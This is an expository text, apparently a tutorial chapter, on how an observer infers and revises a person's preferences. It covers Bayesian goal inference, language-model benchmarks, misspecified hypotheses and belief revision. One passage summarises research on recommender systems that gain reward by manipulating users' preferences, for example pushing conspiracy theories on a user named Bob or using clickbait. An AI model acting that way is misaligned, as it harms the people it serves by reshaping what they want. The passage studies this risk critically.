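The likelihood has to be a probability. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticize Ramachandran and Amir for scoring a reward function by the exponential of β times the chosen actions' total value, without dividing by the corresponding sum over all available actions. For Ana's first meal, this score is e² = 7.4 under both U1 and U2, although U2 makes the choice more probable. Adding 10 to the value of every dish in U3 would not change her choices, but it would raise U3's score from 1 to about 22,000.

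### Following an agent step by step

An observer can infer an agent's goal before the agent finishes by scoring how sensible each step would be for each possible goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a program that does this by finding the most efficient plan for each goal from every state the agent passes through. Actions that reach a goal sooner are more probable under that goal. The program also gives nearby goals a higher prior.

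Suppose Ana walks into a food hall with fish at the left end and soup at the right. If she wants fish, stepping right leaves her two steps farther from her goal than stepping left would. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, she steps left with probability 0.88 if she wants fish and 0.12 if she wants soup. If both goals were equally likely at first, one step to the left raises the probability that she wants fish to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. If both counters were at the left end, the same steps would leave the probabilities unchanged.

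A single action can also make a promising guess much less probable. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, describe someone spelling a word by stacking lettered blocks. When the stack reads "ink" from top to bottom, "pink" seems a likely goal. Then the builder puts t on top of p. Spelling "pink" would now require taking the t off again, so that guess loses most of its probability. In games designed to include such traps, people guessed the word considerably more accurately than a program that only completed partial words, which suggests that people consider whether each move makes sense for the goal.

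### Agents that plan badly

Multiplying the likelihoods of the steps assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of each other. This gives odd results when someone turns round. Suppose Ana takes three steps towards the fish and then starts walking back. Her first step back cancels only one of the three, so the observer still assigns a probability of 0.98 to her wanting fish. The probability doesn't return to one half until she is back where she started. A person watching her would probably reconsider as soon as she turned.

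*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models mistakes as the result of limited planning. The agent searches for a route to its goal but stops after exploring a limited, random number of states. It then heads for the most promising state it found, and plans again only when it finishes this partial plan or something unexpected happens.

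Sequential inverse plan search infers an agent's goal by keeping a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every observation, the method gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened. When the weight becomes concentrated on a few hypotheses, it drops unlikely ones and tries variations on the rest. The method extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it doesn't need to calculate the best policy for every goal in advance.

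One test of sequential inverse plan search uses a maze with three gems and locked doors, where each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realizing that it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumed good planning might conclude that the agent never wanted the blue gem, but the method infers that the agent wanted it and planned badly.

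Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method's inferences with those of eight people watching ten routes, most of them showing poor or failed plans. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a large gap but from a very small sample. In a larger maze test, the method ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, three quarters of the way through the routes. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did no better than guessing among the three gems that could be the goal, because it could not finish calculating the policies for a maze with about 100,000 states. A version of it given the routes in advance reached 80 per cent. In a taxi simulation with only 125 states, the standard Bayesian method could finish the calculation and did better than the new method at the same stage, by 92 per cent to 67. Much of the new method's advantage is therefore computational.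 The new method also worked on routes from five human players, with 79 per cent accuracy in the maze, although nobody knew how those players planned.

### Counting the same evidence twice

How much evidence a long sequence of actions provides depends on where the mistakes occur. Suppose Ana takes five steps to the left in the food hall. If she could have gone wrong independently at each step, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that she wants fish. Suppose instead that she chose a direction at the door, with a 12 per cent chance of getting it wrong, and then walked without reconsidering. The odds are about 7 to 1 after the first step and the same after the fifth.

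Meals can be dependent in the same way. Suppose the notes show fish over soup on five days running, but Ana had ordered all five dinners on Sunday. There was only one decision, and the observer who started with three equally likely functions should end with the probabilities in the second column:

| Function | Counted as one decision | Counted as five |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| U2 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
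| U3 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Counting each dinner separately practically eliminates U3 because of a single order. It also raises the probability that Ana prefers pasta to soup from 0.61 to 0.72, although none of the five menus included pasta. This is because U2, which has the largest gap between fish and soup, also happens to rank pasta above soup. Adding a fourth function, with values 2, 0 and −1, would largely remove this side effect, but not the double counting.

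The remedy is to treat the weekly order as the action or, more generally, to include in the likelihood whatever the choices have in common, such as a four-day cold that could lead the agent to choose soup each day. If the observer can't tell whether the choices were separate, it can calculate the posterior both ways and see whether its conclusion changes.

### Teaching language models to update

Language models increasingly have to infer from conversation what users want, usually without an explicit list of hypotheses. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which makes 624 possible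 users. The model recommends a flight, then learns which one the user chose. After each of five rounds, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights.

For comparison, they built a Bayesian Assistant that starts with all 624 users equally likely and updates exactly. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Some of the results were:

| Recommender | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
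|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B after oracle teaching | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B after Bayesian teaching | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 made a meaningful difference. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work, says that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

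The last rows of the table compare two kinds of training. In oracle teaching, the model learns from conversations in which the assistant always recommends the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, it learns to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Bayesian teaching still worked better for all three models that Qiu and colleagues trained. A likely reason is that the Bayesian Assistant's guesses follow from what the user has done so far, whereas the oracle's early answers depend on preferences nobody could have worked out yet.

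This training covered only flights, but it also raised Gemma's accuracy from 37 to 66 per cent on hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent on real products in a simulated web shop. Every system was less accurate with 500 human users than with simulated ones, because people's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. With the human users, the models trained by Bayesian teaching outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so one careless choice can make it discard a person's real preferences.

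### Beliefs that models hold but don't use

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma more closely. The version trained by Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant on 84 per cent of recommendations, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained by oracle teaching. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes's rule requires. When the Bayesian-taught version disagreed with the Assistant, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice over its last.

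The researchers also used probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to measure what each version had inferred about the user. The oracle-taught version had more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the Bayesian-taught version's beliefs improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-taught version's. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both what the model inferred about the user and how it used those inferences.

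*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap when it tracks the beliefs of seven open models turn by turn. In one task, the models watch 100 tosses of a biased coin. If the first ten include eight heads, an observer who started with no idea of the bias should put the chance of another head at (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75. The smaller models generally stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In another task, the models had to use 50 ratings to identify which of four types of film viewer had given them, then predict that viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

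The models in these three studies are small or old by current standards. More recent ones can make much better use of accumulating evidence, though not all do. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models part of an agent's action sequence and about 14 possible goals on average. The comparison method counts landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a given goal must include. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely:

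| Method | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Goals named | Accuracy with all actions | Goals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4.1 | 45% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 4.6 | 79% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 4.9 | 97% | 1.3 |
| Landmarks | 45% | 1.3 | 99% | 1.2 |

The models' early scores are inflated because the models named four or five goals at once. The change in scores as more of the sequence is observed is more informative. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from having the whole sequence, while GPT-OSS, a small open model, nearly matched the landmark method. GPT-OSS also produced about six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so the difference between those two may have more to do with reasoning length than with knowledge.

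### Old preferences after a life event

Updating is harder when the evidence is indirect. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation with each of 360 users. One user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model being tested later has to pick the response that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

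Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, answered 52.8 per cent of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The test is deliberately hard because it includes only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, all got wrong without seeing the conversations. More importantly, the wrong answers favoured the old preference. Where it was an option, it accounted for 29 per cent of wrong answers on average and more than 25 per cent for every model, compared with the 25 per cent expected if wrong answers were spread evenly.

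Li and colleagues also tested two of the newest models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent. Giving the models only the relevant conversations did not help, so finding the evidence was not the difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores on those conversations by 22 and 11 percentage points respectively.

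After an event such as a new job, it is often reasonable for an observer to assume that a person's old preferences still hold. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5 per cent of the life events they had planned were followed by large changes in several related preferences. But the events in the benchmark usually pointed to a particular new preference. For each of 60 questions, three people who knew the old preference read the relevant conversation, and a majority picked the intended new preference 87 per cent of the time.

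### Questions the evidence does not settle

An observer should also recognize when its evidence is not enough to answer a question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B pairs of similar questions, with only one answerable question in each pair. From Ana's notes, for example, one can infer whether she prefers fish to pasta if her preferences are transitive, but not whether she prefers fish to curry. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings.

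When the known preferences didn't settle a choice, the four models often filled the gap with an assumption. Suppose Ana ranks fish, soup, pasta and bread in that order, and someone asks whether she would rather have fish and bread or soup and pasta. Her ranking doesn't determine the answer, because the first bundle contains both her favorite item and her least favorite. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even over a bundle 20 times as large, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

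Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but with partial orders it led Claude to choose that answer even when the order settled the question. Letting the models write and run code eliminated their errors on large problems that had answers. But even with code, they always got the unanswerable bundle and ranking questions wrong, because they wrote their assumptions into the program. For pairs of dishes, the program needs a simple check that reports the order as unknown if no chain of recorded preferences connects the two in either direction.

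## Finding the cause of behaviour the model did not expect

After the first two meals, the observer put the probability that Ana prefers fish to soup at 0.91. On each of the next five days, she could have either dish and chose soup. A jar of turmeric was on the counter each time, but the observer's notes had no column for it.

Surprising choices like these can have four causes, and each calls for a different response:

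| Cause | What the observer should see | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Occasional surprises with no pattern, mostly between options of similar value | Keep the preferences, and lower β if slips are common |
| A wrong estimate | Surprises in all circumstances, and another hypothesis that fits both old and new choices well | Apply Bayes's rule as usual |
| A change in preferences | One ranking fits up to some date, and another fits afterwards | Give the earlier choices less weight |
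| Something missing from the model | Surprises that come and go with some circumstance, or no hypothesis that fits well | Add the missing option or factor |

The last cause covers everything the observer has left out, including false beliefs and options that Ana didn't really have.

A single soup dinner needs no special explanation. Under U1, the function the observer thought most likely, Ana chooses soup over fish by mistake 27 per cent of the time. But the chance of her doing so five times in a row is only about 1 in 700.

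### How a wrong hypothesis becomes nearly certain

The observer still has only three utility functions to choose from. In the order fish, soup, pasta, they are U1 = (2, 1, 0), U2 = (2, 0, 1) and U3 = (0, 1, 2), and β is still 1. Bayes's rule gives:

| Function | Before the five dinners | Likelihood of one soup dinner | Likelihood of all five | After the five dinners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.0014 | 0.05 |
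| U2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
| U3 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

U3 also ranks pasta first, so the observer is now 95 per cent sure that pasta is Ana's favourite dish. No observation supports this, and she took the soup the only time pasta was on the menu.

The arithmetic is correct. U3 is the only function that ranks soup above fish, so every soup dinner raises its probability, and the observer also becomes more confident in its ranking of pasta. The probabilities must add up to 1 however badly all the hypotheses fit, so one hypothesis can become more probable because the true one is missing. If the observer had started with a fourth function, (1, 2, 0), which ranks soup first, that function would now have a probability of 0.76 and U3 only 0.23.

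### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

A posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another, so the observer also needs an outside standard, such as random choice. Someone tossing a coin at each of the seven meals would produce Ana's choices with probability 1/128, or 0.0078. Under U3 the probability is 0.015, only about twice as high, and under U1 it is 0.0008. The average for the three functions, weighted by their equal priors, is 0.005, so the model as a whole predicted her meals slightly worse than a coin would have. This is a sign that the model may be wrong, but seven meals are too few to prove it.

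The observer can also estimate β from the data. Suppose it considers values of 0, 1 and 3 equally likely at the start. The probability that β is 0, meaning Ana chooses at random, is 0.29 after two meals and 0.57 after seven. The probability of U3 drops from 0.95 to 0.60, because at β = 0 all three functions fit equally well.

This protection can weaken. If Ana takes soup over fish on ten more days with the jar out, the probability of U3 rises to 99 per cent and the probability of random choice falls to about 1 per cent. U3 predicts soup over fish well, so more dinners of the same kind can't show that it is wrong. A menu that includes pasta could, and so could a day without the jar.

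The observer can also check whether the surprises cluster in certain circumstances. Suppose photographs of the kitchen show that the jar was away on the day Ana took fish over soup. The jar then matches her choice on all six days when she chose between these dishes, but there is a one in six chance of this happening by luck. If she also took fish on four more days without the jar, the chance of a perfect match by luck would be 1 in 252. An observer who checks dozens of circumstances will find some that match by luck, so it should test any promising one on new days.

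In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use surprises to improve the inferred reward. They tried to infer the reward used to train language models to be less toxic by comparing the models' outputs before and after that training. Their method puts extra weight on pairs of outputs that the current inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It recovered the true reward more accurately than standard inverse reinforcement learning. Training a model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity nearly as much as training on the true one.

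Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints shrink the feasible reward set. But in Ana's case, giving the soup dinners more weight would only make the observer more certain of U3.

### Robots that estimate how well they understand people

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested the estimation of β on a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It combined each with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, all equally likely at first. Twelve people then guided the arm by hand:

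| Instruction | Among the robot's features? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Nearly equal probabilities for all weights, with β at its lowest values |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop |
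| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Single demonstrations were unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

The third result is the same kind of error as U3. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis fitted them well. In the last task, the robot's formula favoured dropping straight to the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their sensible demonstrations looked poor.

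Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push the arm to correct it while it is moving. The full calculation is too slow for this, so the robot uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Pushing straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high estimate. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup slightly gives a low estimate, which suggests the person wants something else. In a test with 12 more people, the estimates were significantly higher when the person was correcting a feature the robot knew about (p = 0.0017).

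In the final study, 12 participants corrected two versions of the robot on four tasks. One version used a fixed β and the other estimated it. The robot's model included the relevant feature in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. When the feature was missing, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001). When the feature was included, the two versions did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better. This is to be expected, since a robot that ignores a correction it cannot explain still does not learn what the person wanted.

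The studies were small, and the tasks involved only a few features. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a low β doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong choice model. If the robot has a richer set of hypotheses, one of them will usually fit any single demonstration, so it needs more varied evidence to notice that something is missing.

A poor fit sometimes does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. The expert's loss grows with the square of the distance between the two rewards, so halving the distance cuts the loss to about a quarter, and the learned reward does about as well as the expert. This result doesn't help in Ana's case, because no small adjustment to U1 makes her choose soup reliably on some days and fish on others.

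### Habits that look like preferences

Steinhardt and Evans, in an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describe how an observer can misread an agent's values by misunderstanding its available actions, its information or its long-term plans. If Ana can't reach the pasta on the top shelf, an observer who thinks she can will conclude that she avoids it. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them.

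Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal may do worse if it contains small errors about how the work leads to that goal. An observer that picks the model with the best overall accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, that model would wrongly predict that the person keeps doing the boring work.

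Steinhardt and Evans also simulated inferences about a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and delay makes the reward slightly smaller, so a rational agent would do it on the first day or never. One program modelled her as planning well apart from random errors, and estimated the size of those errors. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing the task was worth less than 1 to her. When she finished, its estimate returned almost to where it had started, because it now attributed her behaviour to random errors. A second program that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

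Estimating the noise gave no warning for the first six days, because someone who didn't care about the task would also have waited. An observer should be suspicious of a steady pattern that a common human weakness would also produce.

### Telling a change from a missing factor

Suppose the jar was away at the first two meals. Ana may have switched from the preferences in U1 to those in U3, or she may have had those in U1 all along, with turmeric adding 2 to the value of soup. Under either explanation, her seven meals have a probability of 0.11, about seven times their probability under U3 without a change.

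The observer can distinguish between the two explanations by putting the turmeric jar away. The agent should then choose soup 73 per cent of the time if her preferences have changed, and fish 73 per cent of the time if turmeric is the cause. Each fish dinner without the jar multiplies the odds in favour of turmeric by 2.7, so three in a row would raise even odds to about 20 to 1.

The change explains the meals better than a constant U3 only if the prior probability of that change at that moment was more than about one in seven. Large changes were uncommon even after the life events that Li and colleagues studied, and the observer knows of no such event in Ana's life.

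Records of a whole group are much less useful for detecting changes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a candidate whose support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech. This could mean that 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or that 6 per cent did while 4 per cent switched away. If different people answer each poll, the totals are the same in both cases.

### Fixed preferences and changing ones

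Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguish two ways to incorporate a new fact. Revision applies when the observer learns more about a world that has stayed the same, and update applies when the world has changed. "Update" has a narrower meaning here than in Bayesian updating. They argue that the standard logical rules for revision need drastic changes before they can describe update.

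*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) illustrates the difference with two rooms, A and B. Someone believes that the lights are either on in both rooms or off in both. If a photograph shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room, the light in A must be on too. If the person instead sees a robot enter B, where movement switches on the light, they learn nothing about room A, because the light in B would now be on whether both lights were on or off before.

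The same reasoning applies to tastes. Suppose the observer knows that Ana likes either both grilled and baked fish or neither. It can conclude that she likes grilled fish if it discovers that she has always liked baked fish, but not if a cookery class has just taught her to like baked fish.

Bonanno finds that the two operations differ formally in only two properties, which are stronger for revision, and questions whether either operation describes how people respond to new information. *A Knowledge Based Framework for Belief Change Part II* (1994) adds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Despite these objections, the observer still has to infer in practice whether Ana's tastes changed, because nobody sees such a change, whereas the person in Bonanno's example sees the robot go in.

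A Bayesian observer can allow for this by assuming that preferences have some chance of changing each day. Suppose Ana chooses fish over soup for 20 days and then starts choosing soup, with β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the dishes, whichever she prefers. An observer who assumes fixed preferences needs to see 21 soup dinners before it thinks she probably prefers soup. One that allows a 5 per cent daily chance of a reversal needs only three, but it can never be more than about 97 per cent sure of either preference, even if Ana never changes.

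### When the observer causes the change

An observer that also helps Ana may change what she wants, as in Armstrong's heroin example. Even a robot that only serves her soup every night might lead her to love soup.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add a cognitive state θ to the Markov decision process. This state includes whatever affects how a person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change it. The reward, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ, so the same event can have different values for the same person at different times.

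In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate seeing them at −100, but he rates it at +100 once the system has made him a believer. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so over three or more steps it gets a higher total by influencing him. A system that always uses his initial preferences would leave him alone. But if he were already a believer when it learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he ever changed his mind.

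Acting on someone's initial preferences can also lead the person to reject those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own rule permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it permits is doing nothing. Planning less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust only later, so a system that plans less far ahead can still have an incentive to use it.

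These are toy examples in which the system knows all the possible preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since even full knowledge does not settle which version of Bob the system should serve. Their definition of influence also helps with diagnosis. A system influences someone if that person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. The robot could approximate this comparison by letting Ana cook for herself for a few weeks, although a taste it had already created might last longer.

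Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that designers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They want those changes to be coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. Applying these conditions still requires judging which influence is legitimate, the choice Carroll and colleagues found hard to avoid.

Kanwal and Tran also review psychological evidence that choosing can change preferences. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Ana may have taken the soup on the first of the five days for no particular reason and come to prefer it by the fifth.

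## Revising recorded preferences that new evidence contradicts

Suppose the observer puts the turmeric jar away and Ana still chooses soup over fish. The observer rules out turmeric as the cause and concludes that she now prefers soup. But fish is still ranked above soup in the notes, and soup above pasta, and the observer had used those two entries to derive that she prefers fish to pasta. An observer that stores rankings instead of probabilities needs a rule for deciding which entries to change.

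The observer can easily resolve this conflict by replacing "fish over soup" with "soup over fish" and keeping "soup over pasta". It also withdraws the derived entry, "fish over pasta", because the remaining entries no longer support it.

The decision is harder if Ana chooses pasta over fish instead. The notes contain no earlier choice between those two dishes, but the new choice forms a cycle with the two old entries, fish over soup and soup over pasta. The observer must give up at least one of the old entries, and the new choice doesn't show which.

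### Consistency and minimal change

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same problem for beliefs. The dominant theory dates from 1985 and goes by the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations on a set of beliefs K:

- expansion, K + p, adds the belief p and removes nothing;
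- contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest;
- revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two operations, where ¬p means "not p":

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

An agent can often remove ¬p in several ways without giving up more than necessary. In the theory, the agent selects the best of these ways and keeps only the beliefs that all of them preserve. The choice can depend on entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent should be to give up a belief. Someone who has to abandon either a law of nature or a single reported fact should normally abandon the fact.

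The AGM postulates require the revised set of beliefs to contain the new belief, and to be consistent unless the new belief contradicts itself. They also forbid the agent to remove any existing belief when the new one doesn't conflict with the set.

Sven Ove Hansson extended this approach to preferences in 1995. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates it with a diner who prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi food and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three complete rankings fit the new preference:

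| New ranking, best first | Pairs that change |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's model rules out the last ranking because that ranking changes more than necessary. Grüne-Yanoff defends this conservatism, arguing that changing one's mind takes effort, that preferences store the results of past reasoning, and that people need some stability for their plans and their sense of who they are.

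Those are mainly reasons for the diner to change as little as possible. An observer has a different reason to do so, because the old entries rest on evidence and one new choice casts doubt on only some of them. Even so, the smallest change can be the wrong one. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who comes to prefer Chinese food to one of them may well come to prefer it to both. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that Hansson's model doesn't easily allow for such connections.

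### Revising a CP-net step by step

Cadilhac and colleagues apply the AGM approach to CP-nets, the graphs that show which preferences depend on which circumstances. They take their measure of entrenchment from the graph. The fewer factors a preference depends on, the more reluctant the agent should be to give it up. The preference surrender value (PSV) turns this into a number:

- PSV = 0 for a variable with no parents;
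- PSV = 1 + the highest PSV among its parents, for any other variable.

Variables that depend on one another in a loop have the same PSV. In the example of the traveller to Hong Kong, time of day has a PSV of 0, and stops have a PSV of 1 because her preference about them depends on the time of day.

Given a new preference, the observer then proceeds as follows:

1. Work out what the recorded preferences imply. If nothing contradicts the new preference, add it and stop.
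2. Otherwise, list the sets of changes to the recorded preferences that would remove the conflict.
3. Keep the sets with the fewest changes.
4. If several remain, find the lowest PSV that each one alters, and keep the sets for which this number is highest. This protects the preferences on which others depend.
5. Apply each remaining set of changes separately, and keep only the preferences that appear in all the results.
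6. Add the new preference.

Cadilhac and colleagues work through a case where c over a revises a over b and b over c. Ana's pasta dinner has the same structure. The observer can keep fish over soup and reverse soup over pasta, or keep soup over pasta and reverse fish over soup. Each option changes one entry, and all the dishes are values of the same variable, so the PSV can't distinguish between the options. The two results share only pasta over fish, so the revised record contains only that preference.

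Dependencies can limit the damage. Suppose Ana's preferences among dishes depend on where she eats, and the observer learns that at the canteen she now prefers soup to fish:

| Part of the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Home over canteen | Home over canteen |
| Dishes at the canteen | Fish over soup, soup over pasta | Soup over fish, soup over pasta |
| Dishes at home | Fish over pasta, pasta over soup | Fish over pasta, pasta over soup |

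The new evidence concerns only the canteen, so the observer has no reason to revise the record of her preferences at home or of her preference for eating there.

The PSV matters when a choice involves several features. Suppose the traveller also prefers a window seat, whatever the flight. On a day trip, she turns down a window seat on a flight with a stop and takes an aisle seat on a nonstop flight. Both recorded preferences favour the flight she rejected. Reversing either one would remove the conflict, since each flight would then be better on one feature. The seat preference has a PSV of 0 and the stop preference a PSV of 1, so the observer keeps the seat preference and records that she now prefers nonstop flights by day. She may instead have lost interest in window seats. The graph shows how her preferences depend on one another, which is at best indirect evidence about which of them changed.

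Cadilhac and colleagues prove that the revised net always contains the new preference and is consistent if that preference is. The procedure adds only what follows from the old and new preferences together, removes nothing when the two are compatible, and gives the same result for equivalent statements. They drop the AGM requirement that the record contain everything that follows from it, because they want to work with partial descriptions.

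To predict a choice from a partial net, they fill its gaps by assuming indifference. After the pasta dinner, the observer can't do this for every gap, because if Ana found soup exactly as good as both fish and pasta, she couldn't prefer pasta to fish. It is safer to leave soup unranked against either dish.

### Preferences held as means

Some preferences are extrinsic, meaning that they serve a further goal. Cadilhac and colleagues mention someone who prefers fish to meat only because they expect avoiding meat to lower their cholesterol. That person would have no reason to keep the preference if they learned that meat makes no difference to their cholesterol. A liking for the taste of fish is intrinsic, and the same evidence would not change it.

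Suppose an agent has a goal x and prefers to reach it by means a instead of a′. After evidence e, the agent normally switches to a′ if both of these conditions hold:

P(x | a′, e) > P(x | e)

u(x and a′) × P(x and a′ | e) > u(x and a) × P(x and a | e)

In other words, a′ must help to achieve the goal, and it must now have the higher expected utility.

In their example, a shopper would rather drive than take the bus but learns that all the car parks are full. Suppose a shopping trip is worth 10 by car and 7 by bus, and either would normally succeed with probability 0.9. Driving then has an expected value of 9, against 6.3 for the bus. If the full car parks cut the chance of a successful trip by car to 0.2, driving is worth only 2, so the shopper should switch. (These figures use the chance of success once the shopper has chosen how to travel. The probabilities in the formula also depend on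 how likely the shopper is to choose each means, which could distort the comparison.)

The switch isn't necessary. A CP-net records only that the car is better, so a shopper for whom a trip by car is worth 100 fits the net equally well. Driving would still be worth 20 to that shopper, so they should keep looking for a parking space. An observer who knows only the net can't tell the two shoppers apart.

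People can also keep a preference they can't act on. Someone who is terminally ill may still prefer to be healthy. Cadilhac and colleagues leave such preferences in the net but ignore outcomes the agent considers too unlikely when they predict its actions. An observer who sees the shopper on the bus should therefore check what the shopper believes about parking before revising the recorded preferences.

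Preferences can also change when beliefs don't. In another of their examples, a smoker wants to smoke and wants a peaceful, healthy life, but believes that smoking will make friends nag. The best outcome, smoking in peace, is out of reach, and the net doesn't rank the two realistic ones. The smoker then decides that peace matters more, and the preference for smoking becomes conditional. Given peace, the smoker would rather not smoke, but without it would still want a cigarette. After some months the craving turns into dislike, and the observer can replace the conditional preference with a general one for not smoking.

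### Spohn's holiday and market

In 2009 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn criticized models that treat possible changes of preference as branches of a decision tree. He described two situations:

- Someone is excited about an expensive holiday and can book it now or wait until morning. There is a 50 per cent chance that the holiday will no longer seem worth the price.
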